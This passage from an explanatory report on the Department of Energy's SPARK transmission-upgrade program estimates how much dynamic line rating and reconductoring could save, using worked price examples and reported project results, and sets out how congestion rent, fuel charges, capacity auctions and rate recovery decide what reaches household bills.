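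Raising the line's capacity from 600 to 750 megawatts is a 25 percent increase, which is SPARK's goal for digital upgrades. The goal for physical upgrades is 50 percent, which would bring the line to 900 megawatts. In this example, a project could meet either goal without lowering the market price in B. New demand in B, such as a data center, could also use up the added capacity.

Real power plants vary in cost, so a modest upgrade can sometimes lower the price. Suppose 300 megawatts of B's plants cost $60 and the last 100 megawatts come from an old plant that costs $90. Before the upgrade, the old plant sets the price at $90. With another 150 megawatts from A, B no longer needs the old plant, and the price falls to $60. Each hour, supplying B costs $7,500 less and its buyers pay $30,000 less. The effect on prices depends heavily on which plant the extra imports replace.

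Prices in A can rise. Suppose A uses 800 megawatts itself and has 1,500 megawatts of plants that cost $30, and its next plants cost $40. When it exports 600 megawatts, its plants produce 1,400, all at $30. When it exports 750, they have to produce 1,550, so the last 50 megawatts come from the $40 plants and A's price rises to $40. Buyers in A now pay $8,000 an hour more for their own power. If B's plants all cost $60, as in the table, the price in B doesn't change. The whole system still saves $4,000 an hour, but buyers in the two areas together pay more, and A's power plants earn more. Okullo and colleagues warn that prices can fall in some areas and rise in others in this way.

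The upgrade also saves money only when the line is full. At $4,500 an hour, it would save about $39 million a year if the line were always full, but $4.5 million if it were full for 1,000 hours. The average SPARK project costs about $169 million, so it would need to save about $17 million a year to pay for itself in ten years. If all its savings came from relieving congestion at this hourly rate, the line would have to be full for roughly 3,750 hours a year, or 43 percent of the time.

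Power losses reduce the saving slightly. The heat a wire gives off rises with the square of the current, so carrying 25 percent more power on the same wires increases losses by about 56 percent. If the line lost 12 megawatts when it carried 600, it would lose nearly 19 when it carried 750. At $30 a megawatt-hour, the extra loss would cost about $200 an hour.

Arent and colleagues estimate that congestion has cost the country between $5 billion and $20 billion a year in recent years. Americans buy roughly 4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so congestion costs about 0.1 to 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $1 to $4 a month for an average household. These figures are only a rough guide to what upgrades could save, because market operators usually calculate congestion costs from price differences, which don't match the savings in fuel, and SPARK will relieve only some of the country's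 congested lines.

### Postponing new lines

Upgrades can also save money by delaying a larger project. If a utility can put off a $100 million line for five years and its cost of capital is 7 percent, the delay saves about $29 million in today's money. But construction costs can rise in the meantime. The IEA reports that prices for key grid components have nearly doubled in five years. If the cost of the line rises as fast as the cost of capital, the utility gains nothing by waiting, unless it turns out not to need the line at all.

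Jones and colleagues estimated how much new transmission the western United States could avoid building by mid-century if line limits changed with the weather. They modeled the cheapest mix of power plants and lines under different ways of setting limits. With static limits based on past weather, the region needed 63 to 87 gigawatts of extra line capacity. Dynamic limits reduced this by 13 to 31 percent, though the cheapest mix then included up to 4 percent more generation.

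Adjusting for air temperature alone reduced the need by almost as much, 13 to 29 percent. Sensors therefore added little to the long-term saving in this model, although they could still reduce congestion from day to day. The model grouped nearly 10,000 lines into 798, so it is better evidence for the region as a whole than for any particular line.

Okullo and colleagues report that many utilities consider the extra capacity from dynamic line rating too uncertain for long-term plans, because a utility that assumes good weather could build too little. New wires are easier to include in those plans because their gain depends much less on the weather.

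Upgraded lines can also connect cheaper new power plants that have been waiting to join the grid. The 2035 Report (2024) estimated that widespread reconductoring could save $85 billion in energy system costs by 2035, largely by making room for clean power. SPARK may save less this way because the Department of Energy discouraged projects that prioritized wind and solar. The 2035 Report also cautions that new lines will still be needed. Larry Gasteiger, who heads the transmission industry group WIRES, likewise told Utility Dive when SPARK opened that optimizing the existing grid would not be enough.

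### Extreme weather

Upgrading a line can save much more per hour during extreme weather. Suppose a cold snap forces B to run oil-burning plants at $300 a megawatt-hour, while A can still supply power at $100. The extra 150 megawatts on the upgraded line would save $30,000 an hour, or $1.44 million over two days. At the ordinary rate, saving that much would take 320 hours, or about 13 days.

The Department of Energy's *Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring* webinar listed better sharing of reserves between regions as a goal of SPARK projects. A region with stronger connections to its neighbors can buy less emergency power locally and keep fewer plants on standby. But the neighbors must have power to spare, and they may have none during a storm that covers both regions.

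Reconductoring is more dependable than dynamic line rating because the new wire can carry more power in the same weather.

### Capacity markets

In regions with a capacity market, customers pay for enough power plants to cover the highest expected demand plus a reserve. The market operator may require some of those plants to be inside a particular zone if the lines into it cannot bring in enough power. Upgrading those lines can reduce the number of local plants that customers in the zone have to pay for.

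Suppose B needs 1,150 megawatts of capacity, including its reserve. It can import only 600 megawatts from A, so local plants must provide the other 550. Local plants offer 400 megawatts at $100 per megawatt per day, but the remaining 150 must come from plants that would close if paid less than $250. All local plants therefore receive $250, while capacity in A costs $100. If B's customers pay each area's price for the capacity it provides, the total is $197,500 a day.

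Raising the import limit to 750 megawatts removes the need for the 150 megawatts from the most expensive plants. The local price falls to $100 and the total to $115,000 a day, a saving of about $30 million a year. The price falls because the upgrade replaces all of those plants' output. If the zone still needed some of it, the price would stay at $250.

An operator must be confident that imports will be available when demand peaks, so it is likely to give more credit to new wires than to a limit that depends on the wind. Extra imports also cannot lower the capacity price much if the areas supplying them are short of power plants themselves. Any reduction would take time to reach customers, since an upgrade cannot change the results of past auctions.

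## What have similar upgrades saved in practice?

The most widely quoted saving comes from PPL Electric Utilities, which began using dynamic line rating on three Pennsylvania lines in October 2022. Okullo and colleagues, whose work the Department of Energy helped to fund, report that the technology raised capacity by 15 percent and cut congestion costs by $64 million in one year. Jaffe gave the same figures in *U.S. DOE launches $1.9 billion program to add advanced technologies* (2026) when SPARK opened to applicants. The sensors were clearly worth buying, but $64 million is probably more than they save in an ordinary year.

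### PPL's $64 million

*Variable Transmission Line Ratings* (2024), by Gentle, Alam and colleagues, explains that the figure compares congestion on one line in two successive winters. Congestion on that line, Juniata–Cumberland, cost about $66 million in the winter of 2021–22 and about $1.6 million the next winter, according to a PPL filing cited in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's notice *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024). PPL also reported that congestion of $12 million a year disappeared on two parallel lines between Susquehanna and Harwood.

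PPL spent roughly $1 million on 18 sensors covering about 31 miles of power lines. The lines' normal limits rose about 17 percent above limits that already allowed for air temperature, an adjustment federal rules now require.

However, congestion costs fell across the whole PJM market, from $1,143.5 million in the first half of 2022 to $396.5 million in the first half of 2023, a drop of 65 percent, according to the Independent Market Monitor's *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive*. Gas was unusually expensive in 2022, which widened the gap between cheap and expensive plants. If congestion on Juniata–Cumberland had followed the market, it would have fallen from $66 million to about $23 million without any sensors, and about $21 million of the savings would be attributable to the sensors. This estimate is rough because one line can behave very differently from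 the market and the half-years don't match the winters exactly.

Forecasts from the time also suggest a smaller saving. PPL (2022) told a PJM task force that congestion on the three lines would cost $23.5 million in 2025. In *Market Efficiency Update*, PJM engineer Dumitriu (2021) had projected $11.4 million for Juniata–Cumberland alone, which leaves about $12 million for the other two. In *DLR From the Utility Perspective*, PPL vice president Quier (2023) later said the technology had eliminated $23 million a year, a figure that probably came from the forecast rather than a new measurement. Either way, $23 million a year for all three lines is a better guide to a normal year than $64 million for one of them.

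The sensors were one of several changes planned for these lines. According to PJM (2022), other equipment sometimes limited how much power the Susquehanna–Harwood lines could carry, and PPL planned to replace it in the fall of 2022, just as dynamic rating began. On Juniata–Cumberland, PJM's planners had chosen a $9 million project to replace the wire by December 2023. If PPL finished on schedule, the sensors there worked alone for only about 14 months, and later savings came partly from the new wire. EPRI's *Dynamic Line Rating* (2024) recommends using sensors this way until a larger upgrade is ready.

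PPL's figures cover only the upgraded lines, so they would miss any congestion that moved elsewhere. In Dumitriu's modeling of another PJM line, replacing $770,000 of substation equipment removed all the congestion on that line, but some of it reappeared on a neighboring line and at a larger bottleneck. The upgrade was still worth about $97 million to customers over 15 years. Upgrading the neighboring line as well would have raised the cost to $12 million but added only about $2 million in benefits.

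Even at $23 million a year, PPL's sensors would have paid for themselves in under three weeks. PJM told federal regulators that the lines' higher limits also helped during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, when they spared it from having to adjust power plants' output in very difficult conditions. PPL Electric Utilities' *PPL DLR Additions* (2023) set out a plan to put sensors on five more lines by mid-2024.

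### Results elsewhere

Since 2023, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the wholesale market for much of the Midwest, has let power companies propose switching changes that steer power around full lines. Okullo and colleagues report that this saved at least $24 million in 2024. Zach Zimmerman, who heads a trade group for makers of advanced conductors, gives a benefit of $55.5 million in slides published by ESIG (2026). That figure apparently comes from MISO's February 2026 update. The saving seems to be growing as the process becomes routine. Texas's grid operator has also made it easier to use switching to relieve congestion.

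European grid companies started earlier. FERC's notice describes dynamic line rating on 15 percent of Austria's transmission system, where it saved almost $17 million in congestion costs in 2016. In Italy, 90 monitors saved about $1.25 million per line per year and paid for themselves within two years. In Britain, National Grid put power flow control devices on five circuits. Okullo and colleagues cite an estimated saving of £400 million over seven years, including the avoided cost of conventional upgrades.

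The table divides each saving by the number of people the grid serves. The populations are approximate, and the savings include businesses' share.

| Upgrade | Reported saving | Per person, per year | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL, dynamic line rating, one line | $64 million between two winters | about $1 across PJM | PPL |
| PPL, dynamic line rating, three lines | $23 million a year | about 35 cents across PJM | PPL, probably a forecast |
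| MISO, switching | $24 million in 2024 | about 50 cents | MISO |
| MISO, switching, later figure | $55.5 million | about $1.20 | apparently MISO |
| Austria, dynamic line rating | almost $17 million in 2016 | about $2 | Idaho National Laboratory case study |
| Britain, power flow control | £400 million over seven years | just under £1 | National Grid and the manufacturer |

These projects succeeded, and several cost very little. But they saved at most a dollar or two per person on average, because each relieved a few bottlenecks on a grid serving millions of people. People near those bottlenecks could save much more.

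Dollar figures for reconductoring are harder to find. Okullo and colleagues report that a 32-mile project by Evergy, a utility in Kansas and Missouri, paid for itself within 14 months by reducing congestion. Slides in the AMP and WATT Coalitions' *Advanced Transmission Technologies* put the savings from American Electric Power's Texas project at about $15 million a year. The AMP Coalition represents conductor makers and the WATT Coalition represents companies that sell grid-enhancing technologies, so both benefit from good results.

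Other trials have measured gains in capacity but not financial savings. Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, found an average gain of 42.8 percent on one line. Oncor, a Texas utility, found 6 to 14 percent more capacity on eight lines than limits based on air temperature would allow, and Duquesne Light in Pittsburgh reported a 25 percent gain.

Arent and colleagues note that few independent evaluations of these technologies exist. Utilities and manufacturers also have more reason to publicize a success than a sensor that made no difference. The published results are therefore probably better than what the average SPARK project will achieve.

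### What the models predict

Models predict much larger savings than projects have delivered so far, mainly because the models assume far wider use. In 2021, the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, estimated for the WATT Coalition that dynamic line rating, power flow control and switching software could save $5 billion a year nationally, according to S&P Global. Brattle had studied Kansas and Oklahoma, two windy states where better use of the grid more than doubled the renewable power it could take. Regions with less wind power waiting to connect would probably save less.

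RMI, a nonprofit that works to reduce carbon emissions, studied PJM in 2024. Utility Dive reports that RMI expected about $100 million of equipment to save $1 billion a year in production costs. The engineering firm Quanta Technology modeled 126 gigawatts of proposed power plants and batteries in five states, removed those that looked unlikely to be built, and tested whether the technologies could handle the overloads caused by the rest. In the model, the technologies made room for 6.6 gigawatts by 2027.

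The saving in RMI's study depends heavily on those new plants. PJM's Independent Market Monitor put the market's total congestion costs in 2023 at $1.07 billion, so relieving existing congestion could hardly save $1 billion a year. Most of the saving must come from new wind and solar farms, which burn no fuel and are not a priority for SPARK. RMI also assumed that dynamic rating would raise summer limits 17 percent above static ones. In March 2026, PJM began adjusting limits for air temperature, according to Energy Central, so it can now get part of that gain without sensors.

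Brattle's $5 billion in savings, spread over all electricity sales, would save an average household about $13 a year. RMI's $1 billion would save a household in PJM about $14 a year if households shared in it in proportion to the power they buy. Both estimates assume that customers receive the whole saving.

National studies of reconductoring estimate larger total savings over longer periods. The 2035 Report, for example, estimates savings of $85 billion by 2035. A Department of Energy study that Okullo and colleagues cite found that existing technologies could each help the grid meet another 20 to 100 gigawatts of peak demand. This figure measures capacity, and the savings would depend on where that capacity was located.

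When SPARK opened, Julia Selker, the WATT Coalition's executive director, said in North American Clean Energy's *Federal Funding Will Support Advanced Transmission Technologies* that the technologies could save billions of dollars if companies used them nationwide. The models are consistent with that as a national total, but each billion dollars saved per year comes to only about $2.60 a year per household, after subtracting the share that goes to businesses.

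### The most that relieving congestion could save

Congestion on the US grid cost more than $12 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Congestion for 2024* (2025), an annual estimate by the consulting firm Grid Strategies. Before 2021, the total was no more than $6–8 billion a year. The Department of Energy used similar figures in a July 2026 draft study: $21 billion in 2022, $11 billion in 2023 and $12 billion in 2024. The department expects the cost to keep rising, Utility Dive reports.

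S&P Global (2025) gives a lower figure of $7.9 billion for 2024, but it covers only the organized wholesale markets. Other regions publish no comparable prices. Grid Strategies' *2023 Transmission Congestion Report* explains how to estimate a national figure by scaling up the known costs according to peak demand, so the $12 billion is partly an extrapolation.

Congestion costs of $12 billion a year come to 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour when spread over the country's electricity sales. For an average household using 860 kilowatt-hours a month, that is about $2.60 a month, or $31 a year, a little under 2 percent of the average bill in 2024. If SPARK removed a quarter of all US congestion, which would be a remarkable result for 31 projects, the average household would save about $8 a year.

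The cost is higher in some regions. MyChesCo reported in *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* that PJM's congestion costs rose 81 percent in 2025 to $3.17 billion. Divided among 67 million people, after taking out the share for businesses, that is about $45 a year for a household of two and a half people, or just under $4 a month. The cost may be higher in 2026. Energy Central cites an estimate by Gridraven, which sells line-rating software, that PJM's congestion cost more than $560 million between late March and early May.

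These totals are not an exact ceiling on savings. They measure congestion rent, and market operators return some of that money to customers. MyChesCo reports that PJM returned only 59.4 percent during part of its latest planning period. In the earlier example, the rent was $18,000 an hour with a 600-megawatt line between areas A and B. Raising the limit to 1,000 megawatts cut what B's buyers paid by $30,000 an hour, which is more than the rent. But if B's buyers had been getting the rent back, they would have gained only $12,000 an hour. Congestion relief can also reduce capacity costs, which these totals exclude.

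PPL's result cannot be typical. Its three lines saved perhaps $23 million a year over 31 miles, or about $750,000 a mile. At that rate, SPARK's nearly 21,000 miles of grid-enhancing technologies would save about $16 billion a year, which is more than congestion costs the whole country. PPL chose some of the most congested lines on its network, and most of SPARK's miles will have much less congestion to relieve.

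An upgrade's savings also depend on when it adds capacity. The Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) found that most congestion costs fall in 5 percent of hours, or about 440 hours a year. An upgrade captures most of the available saving if it works in those hours, but may save very little if it adds capacity only on mild, windy nights.

### Why utilities have been slow to adopt them

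Sensors can pay for themselves in weeks, but utilities haven't installed them everywhere, partly because utilities earn more profit when they add more to their rate base. Quier said PPL had used a $250,000 sensor system instead of an estimated $50 million rebuild. At a return of 7 percent, the rebuild would earn about $3.5 million in its first year and the sensors $17,500. The utility also doesn't usually keep the congestion savings, because its customers or their suppliers were paying those costs.

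PPL installed the sensors anyway, so the incentive doesn't decide every case, but it helps explain why RMI and others want regulators to let utilities keep part of the savings. New York lawmakers considered but did not pass a higher return for cost-effective projects. A 2024 Minnesota law requires large transmission owners to study the technologies every two years and lets them recover the full cost of approved projects, including a return. By May 2026, 19 states had passed laws on advanced transmission technologies, according to Zimmerman's slides.

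Utilities also have engineering reasons for caution. PPL itself told federal regulators that dynamic ratings cannot fix reliability violations because they "cannot guarantee higher ratings in peak cases." Running lines closer to their true limits leaves less margin when equipment fails, and utilities may have to adjust protective equipment and secure the sensors against hackers. Some members of the user group behind Okullo and colleagues' report worried that a rule requiring them to consider the technologies for every project would become a box-checking exercise.

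The cost varies too. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Northwest, paid $50,000 for each sensor in a trial and another $17,500 to install it. Long lines and mountainous routes need more sensors. According to a document from Pennsylvania's Public Utility Commission, PPL is a leader, but dynamic rating isn't cost-effective on every project.

The simplest improvement has also faced delays. It adjusts a line's limit to the air temperature and needs no sensors on the line. FERC set a deadline of July 2025 for this change but gave New York's grid operator until the end of 2028. In 2024, FERC asked for comments on a further rule that would make utilities account for wind on congested lines.

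Trade groups disagree about how well utilities are doing. Selker told Levy and Daly that US utilities lag behind those in places like Europe, despite earlier federal spending to develop and test the technologies. Drew Maloney, who heads the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, replied that they make a "significant investment" each year in new technologies to strengthen the grid and reduce outages.

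Selker and Maloney can both be right, because a utility can spend heavily on its grid and still neglect cheap ways to get more from it. The way regulators set profits would encourage that. The record on dynamic line rating favors Selker. Slovenia's grid operator has used it on 31 lines since 2016 and Belgium's has used it on 33, while no US utility used it in both daily operations and the wholesale market until PPL did in 2022. Maloney's reply was about total investment in new technology, which doesn't show how much went to these tools.

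Federal grants could overcome some of this reluctance, but they may also pay for work that utilities would have done anyway. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters in September that he didn't know whether the SPARK projects would have gone ahead without federal money. Many recipients had been considering them, he said, but hadn't "quite pulled the trigger." If a grant brought a project forward by just a year or two, only the savings from those years can be credited to the program.

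## How much of the saving reaches households?

In most states where one regulated utility owns both the power plants and the wires, customers get all or nearly all of any saving on fuel, usually within about a year. In competitive states, a saving reaches customers only if the market price falls or they get back the congestion rent. Customers in the PJM market have recently been getting back a little over half of that rent. Under either system, households share the saving with businesses.

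### Regulated states

A regulated utility's main rates change only after a general rate case, a full review of its costs. These reviews may be years apart, and fuel prices change too quickly to wait for them, so regulators let utilities adjust a separate charge for fuel and purchased power between cases. S&P Global's *Adjustment Clauses State by State Overview* lists this as the most common kind of adjustment.

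The fuel charge is based on a forecast of the utility's spending. If the utility spends less than forecast, it lowers the charge to repay customers the difference. In Missouri, regulators compare the forecast with actual spending every 8 or 12 months, depending on the utility, according to RMI's *Fuel-Cost Sharing* (2025). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) updates its fuel charge every month.

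Most regulated states pass the whole fuel saving on to customers. *Fuel Cost Sharing Factsheet Georgia*, by Daniel, Salonga and colleagues, reports that Georgia's utilities keep none of it, and RMI's *Fuel Cost Sharing Factsheet Nevada* (2026) describes the same rule in Nevada. But in nine states at least some utilities keep part of a saving and bear part of any overspending.

The table applies several states' rules to a utility that expects to spend $1 billion on fuel and power. A line upgrade saves the utility $10 million in the first year, and its other costs match the forecast.

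| State | Rule | Customers get | Utility keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Nevada | Customers get the whole difference | $10 million | nothing |
| Missouri | Utility keeps 5% | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Montana (NorthWestern Energy) | Utility keeps 10% | $9 million | $1 million |
| Wyoming (Rocky Mountain Power) | Utility keeps 20% | $8 million | $2 million |
| Wisconsin | Utility keeps any difference within 2% of the forecast | nothing | $10 million |

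Wisconsin's rule protects customers from small cost increases, but it can also let the utility keep a modest saving. In all these states, the utility keeps its share only until the forecast includes the upgrade, and after that customers get the full benefit.

Colorado, Indiana and Oklahoma, three of SPARK's biggest recipients, are not among the nine states, so their households should receive their full share of any fuel saving. That share may be small. If the utility in the example sells 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a $10 million saving comes to 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 34 cents a month for an average household. If the utility's other fuel costs rose by just over 1 percent, the increase would cancel out the saving.

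A utility that passes the full saving on to customers has less reason to look for it. Daniel and colleagues estimate that sharing between utilities and customers could have saved Georgia's customers $43.7 million between 2020 and 2024. RMI favors sharing, and the estimate depends on how utilities would have responded.

### Competitive states

In a competitive state, a household buys power from a supplier, usually at a price fixed for months or years. If the wholesale price falls during that time, the household keeps paying the old price. The gain goes to the supplier, or to whoever has already sold the supplier power at a fixed price.

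How long this lasts depends on the contract. Many Texas households choose a fixed price for a year, so they could benefit when they renew. In Pennsylvania, PPL Electric Utilities resets its default price every June and December, but some of the contracts behind that price date from earlier auctions.

Savings reach households more slowly in New Jersey, where utilities hold an auction each February for about a third of households' default supply, covering three years from June. If an upgrade lowered the wholesale price in March 2030, the first cheaper contracts would start in June 2031 and cover a third of the supply. The full reduction would arrive in June 2033. These contracts also protect households when prices rise.

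Suppliers can shorten the delay by lowering their bids before an upgrade is finished. They are more likely to do this for a new wire with a firm completion date than for sensors whose benefit depends on the weather.

### Where the saving goes when the price doesn't fall

Under regulation, customers can benefit from lower fuel costs even if no market price changes. In a wholesale market, the saving may first appear as congestion rent, the difference between what buyers pay and what generators receive when power lines are congested.

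In the earlier example, area B could import only 600 megawatts from area A, and its buyers paid $60,000 an hour. B's own plants received $24,000 and A's plants received $18,000 for the imports, which left $18,000 in congestion rent.

After the upgrade to 750 megawatts, buyers still paid $60,000. B's plants received $15,000 and A's plants $22,500, leaving $22,500 in congestion rent. The rent had risen by $4,500, exactly the amount the upgrade saved.

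What B's buyers gain therefore depends on how much of the rent they get back:

| Line limit | Congestion rent, per hour | B's net cost if buyers get all of it back | If they get 55% back | If they get none back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | $18,000 | $42,000 | $50,100 | $60,000 |
| 750 MW | $22,500 | $37,500 | $47,625 | $60,000 |
| 900 MW | $27,000 | $33,000 | $45,150 | $60,000 |
| 1,000 MW | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

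If buyers get back 55 percent of the congestion rent, the first upgrade saves them $2,475 an hour instead of $4,500. Once the line can carry all the power B needs, the price at B falls to $30 and the rent disappears. Buyers then gain regardless of the rules on congestion rent.

### Who receives the congestion rent

PJM distributes congestion rent through two kinds of rights. One kind, a financial transmission right, pays its holder the difference in price between two places. In the example, before the upgrade, a right covering 600 megawatts from A to B would pay $18,000 an hour. PJM sells these rights at auction, and the buyers include trading firms that serve no customers.

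An auction revenue right entitles its holder to money from the sale of financial transmission rights. PJM gives auction revenue rights to the companies that supply customers, because the customers pay for congestion. A supplier can take the auction money, or claim the financial transmission right and collect the actual congestion rent.

Suppose a trading firm pays $13,000 an hour for the right from A to B. The supplier receives that $13,000 regardless of what the right pays out. The firm makes a $5,000 profit if the right pays $18,000, and loses $4,000 if congestion is low and the right pays only $9,000.

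The suppliers' share has varied widely. Haas (2025), of PJM's Independent Market Monitor, Monitoring Analytics, gives figures in *FTR Market Issues* for years running from June to May. Suppliers received 142 percent of what their customers paid for congestion in 2019–20, when congestion was unusually low, but 32 percent in 2021–22, when it more than doubled. In 2024–25 they received $1.13 billion of $2.02 billion, or 56 percent. From 2011 to September 2025 the overall figure was 69 percent.

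More recent figures are similar. PJM's Independent Market Monitor found that 55.3 percent came back in the ten months to March 2026, and put the total shortfall since 2011 at $6.8 billion. Congestion cost PJM's customers about $2 billion in the first three months of 2026, four times as much as in the same months of 2025.

Haas argues that the rights don't match how customers use the grid. PJM bases suppliers' rights on historical routes from power plants to customers. In 2024–25, about 78 percent of those rights were for routes within the customers' own utility zone, but 85 percent of the congestion customers paid for arose outside it. More than half of the financial rights, measured in megawatts, are for routes from one power plant to another, on which no household or business pays for congestion.

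The mismatch produces very different results from place to place. The table covers June to September 2025:

| Utility zone | Congestion customers paid for | Amount returned | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore Gas and Electric | $57 million | $93 million | 164% |
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | $248 million | $396 million | 159% |
| PPL (Pennsylvania) | $57 million | $23 million | 41% |
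| American Electric Power (Ohio and nearby states) | $188 million | $50 million | 27% |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | $156 million | $33 million | 21% |
| PECO (Philadelphia area) | $55 million | –$0.5 million | –1% |

PECO's figure is negative because its suppliers owed more in related charges than they received. Four summer months are too few to show a long-term pattern, but they do show how much a local result can differ from the average.

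Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, recommends giving customers the rights to all congestion revenue in its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). California's market monitor has long criticized that state's auctions on similar grounds. Supporters argue that traders take on risk and help suppliers lock in their costs, a benefit not captured by the share of congestion revenue returned to customers. That may justify some profit for traders, but it is hard to see why customers in Philadelphia should get nothing back while those in Baltimore get more than they paid.

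The returned money reduced wholesale power costs by about $5.20 per megawatt-hour, after related charges, from January to July 2026, according to figures in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). That would be about $4.50 a month for an average household. However, the money goes to suppliers, so households benefit only to the extent that competition or regulation makes suppliers pass it on.

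The earlier estimate of about $5 a year per household assumed a ten-year payback. If the whole saving were congestion rent and customers got 55 percent of it back, that figure would fall to less than $3.

### Winners and losers by location

Households have the most to gain from an upgrade where full lines keep out cheaper power. During two hot spells in August and September 2026, line limits trapped generation in some parts of PJM while zones in Washington, D.C., Maryland and Virginia were congested, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026). Upgrading the lines into those zones would let more of the trapped power reach them. Where lines are rarely full, an upgrade would barely change the cost of power.

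The gain can be especially large where a line is overloaded. If no power plant can relieve the overload, PJM may temporarily let the line exceed its limit and apply a penalty price, normally $2,000 a megawatt-hour in the real-time market. Monitoring Analytics found that these penalties added an average of $14.75 a megawatt-hour to the price of power in the first half of 2026, up from $5.32 a year earlier. They accounted for 45 percent of the increase in the average price. Many of the overloads on the largest lines occurred during Winter Storm Fern in January.

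Upgraded lines could avoid some of these penalties, but PJM could also avoid some by changing its practice. PJM often triggers a penalty by lowering a line's limit in its software, typically by 5 percent. The monitor considers about 94 percent of the penalties triggered this way to be incorrect.

Households near the cheap power plants may pay more, as buyers in area A did when their price rose from $30 to $40. In a state with a competitive electricity market, such as Ohio, the extra money would go to the plants' owners.

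A regulated state can better protect its customers from higher market prices. West Virginia's utilities own power plants and sell electricity into PJM, so a higher market price increases their revenue. Regulators usually credit at least part of that revenue to customers, which can offset the higher price or even lower their bills.

Households that already get back most of their congestion costs through credits have less to gain, because the credits shrink when congestion falls. In Baltimore, where customers received more in credits than they paid for congestion in the summer of 2025, the lost credits could outweigh the savings. Philadelphia's customers had no credits that could shrink and offset their savings.

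### The charges that stay the same

Transmission and distribution charges don't fall when congestion does. They pay for building and maintaining the lines, which costs about the same however much power they carry.

Energy and transmission charges can move in opposite directions, as they did in PJM in early 2026. Between January and March, the energy cost of wholesale power fell from $155 to $40 a megawatt-hour as the winter emergency passed, according to Monitoring Analytics. Transmission costs rose from $17.38 to $21.25 a megawatt-hour because the total transmission bill stayed at about $1.4 billion a month while customers used less electricity.

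### Waiting for capacity auctions

Savings on capacity can take longer because PJM sets those prices years ahead. In July, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reported on the most recent auction, which covered the year from June 2028 to May 2029. Monitoring Analytics put that year's charges at $16.4 billion. An upgrade finished in 2027 or 2028 can therefore do little to reduce what customers pay for capacity before June 2029.

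PJM planned to hold its next auction, for the following year, in December 2026. State ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay it until data centers are removed from the demand forecast (Howland, 2026). A delay would not necessarily postpone SPARK's benefits, and it could give PJM more time to learn which upgrades will be ready.

An upgrade can affect the price in a capacity auction before it is finished, because PJM can count new lines and wires that it expects to be in service by the year the auction covers. Texas has no capacity market, so its households don't face this delay.

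### When bills could change

Construction is the longest wait for many projects.

The timetable is for a project that receives its award in January 2027, the last month the U.S. Department of Energy expects to make awards. Sensors and software take two years, and new wires take the full 48 months. The dates are when a customer could first see a change if the upgrade lowers the cost of power in that area.

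| Customer | What has to happen first | Sensors ready in January 2029 | New wires ready in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA region | TVA lowers its monthly fuel charge and the local utility passes it on | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| Most other regulated states | The utility updates its fuel charge, often once a year | 2029 to early 2030 | 2031 to early 2032 |
| Texas, one-year fixed contract | The household renews its contract | During 2029 | During 2031 |
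| Pennsylvania, PPL default supply | New contracts replace old ones | June 2029 or later | June 2031 or later |
| New Jersey, default supply | February auctions replace a third of the contracts each year | June 2029, with the full effect by June 2031 | June 2031, with the full effect by June 2033 |
| PJM capacity charges | PJM counts the higher limit in an auction | June 2030 or later, probably with little effect | June 2031 or later |

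Some sensors could be working a year or more earlier. City-owned utilities and cooperatives may take more or less time, depending on when their councils or boards revise rates.

Even on these dates, a household may not notice the saving. The energy part of PJM's wholesale cost averaged $24 more per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier. If suppliers passed on the full increase, it would add about $21 to an average household's monthly bill, enough to hide a saving of a dollar or less.

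## Who pays the $3.35 billion that the grants do not cover?

Electricity customers will pay most of it. Utilities put up the money and recover it through their rates, usually over several decades. At a typical annual cost of 12 percent of the investment, $3.35 billion would add about $400 million a year to bills, or $4 for each of the 100 million people the Department of Energy cites. That is $10 a year for a household of two and a half people. If businesses pay in proportion to the electricity they use, a little under $4 of that would appear on the household's own bill.

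These amounts are small next to the roughly $17 billion a year that customers in the PJM market alone already pay for transmission. But the savings from SPARK may be small too, so whether a household gains can depend on the cost.

### What recipients have to contribute

Small utilities in the Grid Resilience track must cover at least 25 percent of a project's cost, and all other recipients must cover at least 50 percent. On a $20 million project, those minimums are $5 million and $10 million.

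The recipients are putting up about $1.45 billion more than the $1.9 billion they would need to match the federal money if each paid exactly half of its project's cost. Those whose budgets are public are paying close to half, so some of the others must be paying a much larger share. These are most likely the recipients whose projects cost far more than $500 million, because the department expected to give no project more than $250 million.

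### How an investor-owned utility recovers its share

A for-profit utility raises its share by borrowing and using shareholders' money. When the upgrade enters service, the utility adds that amount to its rate base. Customers then pay interest on the debt and a return on equity, the profit regulators allow on the shareholders' money. They also repay the original cost in yearly installments, called depreciation, over the life of the equipment.

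The table adds up the first-year cost of a new transmission wire, using round figures. It assumes that shareholders and lenders each provide half the money.

| Cost | Assumption | Share of the original investment |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 10% on half the investment | 5.0% |
| Interest | 5% on the other half | 2.5% |
| Income tax on the shareholders' return | 21% federal rate | 1.3% |
| Depreciation | Equal installments over 40 years | 2.5% |
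| Property tax and upkeep | Rough allowance | 1.0% |
| Total | | 12.3% |

A 10 percent return is close to what federal regulators allow. In October 2024, FERC set a base return of 9.98 percent for transmission owners in MISO, the Midwestern market, and utilities that join a regional market can often collect another half a point. A return one percentage point higher would raise the total in the table by about 0.6 percentage points. If investor-owned utilities paid the whole $3.35 billion, customers would pay about $21 million more a year.

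The yearly cost falls as customers pay off the investment, because the utility earns a return only on the unpaid balance. By the twentieth year, it would drop from 12.3 percent to about 8 percent, or from $400 million to around $265 million.

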